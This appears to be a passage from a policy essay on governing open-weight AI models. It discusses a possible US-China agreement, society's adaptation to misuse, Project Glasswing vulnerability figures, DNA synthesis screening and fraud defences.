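The United States and China have started to talk about AI. In May 2026, Lawder reported for Reuters that they planned a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also promise a communication channel for AI incidents. *US,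 China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports Bessent's announcement on November 11 that the dialogue had begun. The September statements commit the two governments to exchange views on risks and benefits, but set no rule about releasing weights.

An agreement on open weights would need a good deal more:

- a capability limit that both governments measure with the safeguards removed, and that doesn't rise whenever somebody releases a better model
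- tests whose results each side trusts
- a promise by each government to stop its own developers from publishing models above the limit, and its platforms from hosting them
- advance warning to defenders in other countries when a release comes close to the limit
- a way for other countries that produce open models, such as France, to join.

Compliance would be unusually easy to check in one respect, because a country can't secretly publish a powerful model for everyone to download, even if it trained the model in secret. Once the weights were out, the other side could test them to see whether the developer had broken the limit. By then it would be too late to withdraw the model, so the agreement would rely on the penalty to deter governments from a breach.

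MacCarthy thinks the US could offer access to its market in return for compliance with its safety rules, and that it weakens its own position by exempting open models. But a month earlier, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had advised keeping open-source policy and access to US models out of talks between the two countries. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practices, with experts in both delegations. Such an exchange would be easier to sustain, but it would leave out the decisions that matter most for open weights.

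It is also unclear who could make such a deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries the people who know how to test models often lack authority, which rests with officials who don't have that expertise. No single US institution is in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release.

Biological weapons are the most realistic subject for a first agreement. Amodei believes limited cooperation may be possible there because it is in China's interest too, and a pandemic would spread beyond the country where it began. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, since both governments have uses for it themselves and neither would want to reveal exactly how capable its models are.

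## Preparing society for models without safeguards

Laws and agreements can limit which models are released in future, but they can't recall the ones people already have. Governments, companies and hospitals therefore also need to plan for attackers who use models that won't refuse any request.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this kind of planning "adaptation", which takes the spread of an AI capability as given and tries to reduce the harm that follows. They compare it to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others help people live with a warmer climate. They also think adaptation makes openness easier to defend, because a society that can't withstand the misuse of open models has little choice but to restrict them, which also hurts everyone who uses them well.

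### The adaptation buffer

A new AI capability usually appears first in an expensive closed model and becomes widely available later. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, named this gap the adaptation buffer. It is the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. In symbols,

$$B = t_{\text{wide}} - t_{\text{forecast}}$$

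where t_forecast is the date when people can clearly foresee the capability and t_wide is the date when almost anyone can use it. If a preparation takes time A, it will be ready only if A is no longer than B.

Toner would lengthen the buffer with limited restrictions that delay wide availability and better tests that forecast capabilities earlier. She opposes trying to withhold a capability forever, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

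AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Society can have longer to prepare if somebody acts on a forecast before the first closed model with a given capability arrives. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which were investing in stronger infrastructure by 2024 because they expected AI to get good at finding software flaws.

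### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations by when they interrupt an attack. A criminal might, for example, use a model to write an email that tricks a hospital clerk into revealing a password.

Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The hospital could stop publishing staff addresses, and the police could make punishment more likely. Defence makes the attempt fail, for example if the hospital's system also requires a code from the clerk's phone. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is inside. For example, the hospital could restore its records from a backup the criminal couldn't reach.

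A simple way to put this together is

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times L$$

where N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and L is the average damage from a success. Avoidance lowers N, defence lowers p and remedy lowers L. Halving all three would cut the harm by seven eighths, and nobody would need to know which model the attacker had used.

| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
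|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a hospital's computers | Prosecute gangs across borders | Install updates, require a second login step | Backups, spare systems, compensation |
| Biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Protective equipment, broad vaccines | Early detection, rapid production of treatments |
| Payment fraud | Make accounts harder for criminals to open | Hold suspicious payments | Reimburse victims |
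| Abuse imagery | Prosecute people who make it or supply the tools | Block uploads | Take down copies, support victims |

### From April to August 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. By May 22 these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In late August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has an ability to build exploits comparable to Mythos Preview's, so defenders had a head start of a little under five months.

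Nobody outside the programme knows how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed in that time, and Anthropic gave no figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without a public record. Mozilla showed that quick repairs were possible when it found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model.

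Anthropic does publish figures for a separate search, in which it scans open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to the software's maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,600 | 421 |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

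*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the first counts of reports and fixes. The September row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the last row comes from Anthropic (2026). The September row is the closest to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so the best public figure for the interval is about 421 fixes, all of them in open-source software.

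Even that number is uncertain. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found only 202 fixes in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its totals. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217, while Anthropic's total had reached 629. KIberblick thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism is sound and part misreads Anthropic's figures. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier had called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

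Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and fixed about 23. The number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At that rate of fixing, clearing them would take almost four years, even with no new reports.

Some of those reports don't need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. Claude also seems to overstate severity. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. But somebody still has to read a bad report to find out that it is bad. In *The next circle of security hell*, an account of the flood of reports, open-source developer Górny (2026) complains that "everyone and their chatbot became security researchers".

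The slow part of securing software used to be finding flaws, but now it is checking them and writing fixes. Volunteers do much of this work, and some have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that control their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, these companies used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

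The usual rules for disclosing software flaws also suit a slower pace of change. By convention, the person who finds a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days while the maintainer works on a fix. For a flaw reported in June, that period had not ended when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

VulnCheck reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the figures can't confirm it. Exploitation would also be rare if a head start had let defenders patch the flaws widely enough to make them of little use to attackers.

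### DNA orders

Defenders have a way to prevent biological misuse that they don't have with hacking, because a model can explain how to work with a virus but can't supply the DNA. Laboratories usually order long pieces of synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen their orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Removing a model's refusals doesn't affect this screening.

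The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Synthetic DNA is much easier to get, but each attacker still has to obtain it, whereas one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified version with everyone.

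Screening has mostly been voluntary. Members of the industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, commit to it and are commonly credited with about 80% of the world's capacity. Screening could stop a smaller share of attackers, since someone who expects to fail the check can look for a company that doesn't make one. Machines that let a laboratory produce its own DNA offer another way around these companies' checks, and screening software has to detect AI-designed sequences that look unlike anything on its lists.

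President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, which left the US rules unsettled. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

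A condition on research grants gives companies a commercial reason to screen, because they want to sell to universities. But it binds only grant-funded buyers, who are the least likely to be dangerous. Requiring every seller to screen would do more, especially if the main producing countries all adopted the requirement.

### Fraud and abuse imagery

Fraud requires no laboratory supplies. Saxe expects fine-tuned open models to run long investment and romance scams in convincing everyday language with very little human supervision. That would greatly increase the number of attempted scams, but the money still has to be transferred, which gives banks a chance to intervene. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

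Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, which gives both a reason to spend money on defences against fraud.

Abuse imagery often has no equivalent of the bank, because making the image is already harmful and the image may never leave a private computer. Platforms can compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. The police then have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs rescuing, so convincing fakes take time away from real cases.

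Help for victims mostly starts after an image is published. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal can stop a victim's classmate from finding the image, but it doesn't delete copies on other people's phones.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The industry letter that Microsoft published in July argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the models have to be open. Whether they do depends on what attackers and defenders would each use if open models weren't available.

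Many defenders can use closed models. Anthropic lifts some safeguards for security professionals it has verified, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own hacking model more permissive in June. An attacker who uses a closed model has to keep creating fake accounts and leaves a record of targets and methods on the company's servers. Saxe thinks this deterred many attackers. Open weights remove that deterrent, which never applied to verified defenders.

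By this comparison, openness itself helps attackers more than it helps a large bank with a Glasswing invitation. It is more useful to defenders who have no invitation, can't send their data to another company, or run into refusals during an emergency, as Hugging Face did in July. Glasswing had invited only about 200 organisations by June. Saxe considers GLM-5.2 an emergency, but still wants strong models to reach far more defenders and security vendors, even if some attackers get access too.

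GLM-5.3 has already been useful for defence. According to news.baeke.info (2026), the flaws that Z.ai and Chinese security teams found with it had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and the oldest dated from 1981. But when Z.ai announced the model, it had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws and was keeping the rest under embargo. There seem to be too few people to handle the flaws found with either open or closed models.

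In the long run, defenders should have an advantage, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker's secret flaw is valuable only until somebody else finds it. In the short run, attackers have less to do, because defenders must also write the fix, distribute it and get people to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, leaving users less time to update. Whether defenders gain the advantage therefore depends more on how quickly ordinary organisations install updates than on which models defenders have.

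### Who pays for the slowest

Hospitals often struggle to install software updates quickly. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier for the versions it still supported. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. Updating a hospital computer can mean taking a scanner out of use or waiting for its manufacturer to approve the change. A small firm may have no one responsible for updates.

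By default, the losses fall on the victims, including patients who had no say in how the hospital ran its computers. An article in Lawfare argued in June that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone runs a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, by putting less effort into export bans and more into tightening security across public and private systems. It said this would be a "heavy lift". Toner likewise suggests a large public programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure.

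It would be cheaper for software makers to do much of the work, since one manufacturer can fix a flaw once for thousands of clinics. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to handle flaws and provide security updates while they support a product. However, most of its duties start in December 2027, and it excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

Volunteers who give their software away have no customers to charge, so the natural source of money for maintaining it is the companies that sell products built on it. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers deal with reports. It seems obliged to do at least this much, since many of the reports are its own. None of these measures would help a clinic that can't afford to replace an old machine. The clinic would probably need public money or a compensation scheme, which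 Bernardi and colleagues also suggest.

### Harms that leave no time

Adaptation can be too slow. Toner raises this objection to her own proposal, conceding that a buffer may be very short or the necessary changes very hard. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after the damage was well understood, whereas the lag in hacking is currently months.

Toner also worried that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something close to this happened when Z.ai trained GLM-5.2's base model further to make GLM-5.3.

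Society can prepare in part by building defences before anyone forecasts a specific attack. Backups and a second login step protect a hospital against software flaws nobody has found yet. Stockpiled masks, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses would also help in a natural outbreak, so the money spent on them wouldn't be wasted if no attack came.

These measures reduce a pandemic's toll but can't reverse it. With fraud, banks can learn from the first thousand cases, compensate those victims and protect later ones. A pandemic might need only one successful attempt, and the damage would be enormous before anyone could learn from it. If a model would make such an attempt much easier and the defences would take ten years to build, a seven-month buffer would help little. The developer, and any others with equally capable models, would have to withhold the weights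 until the defences were ready.
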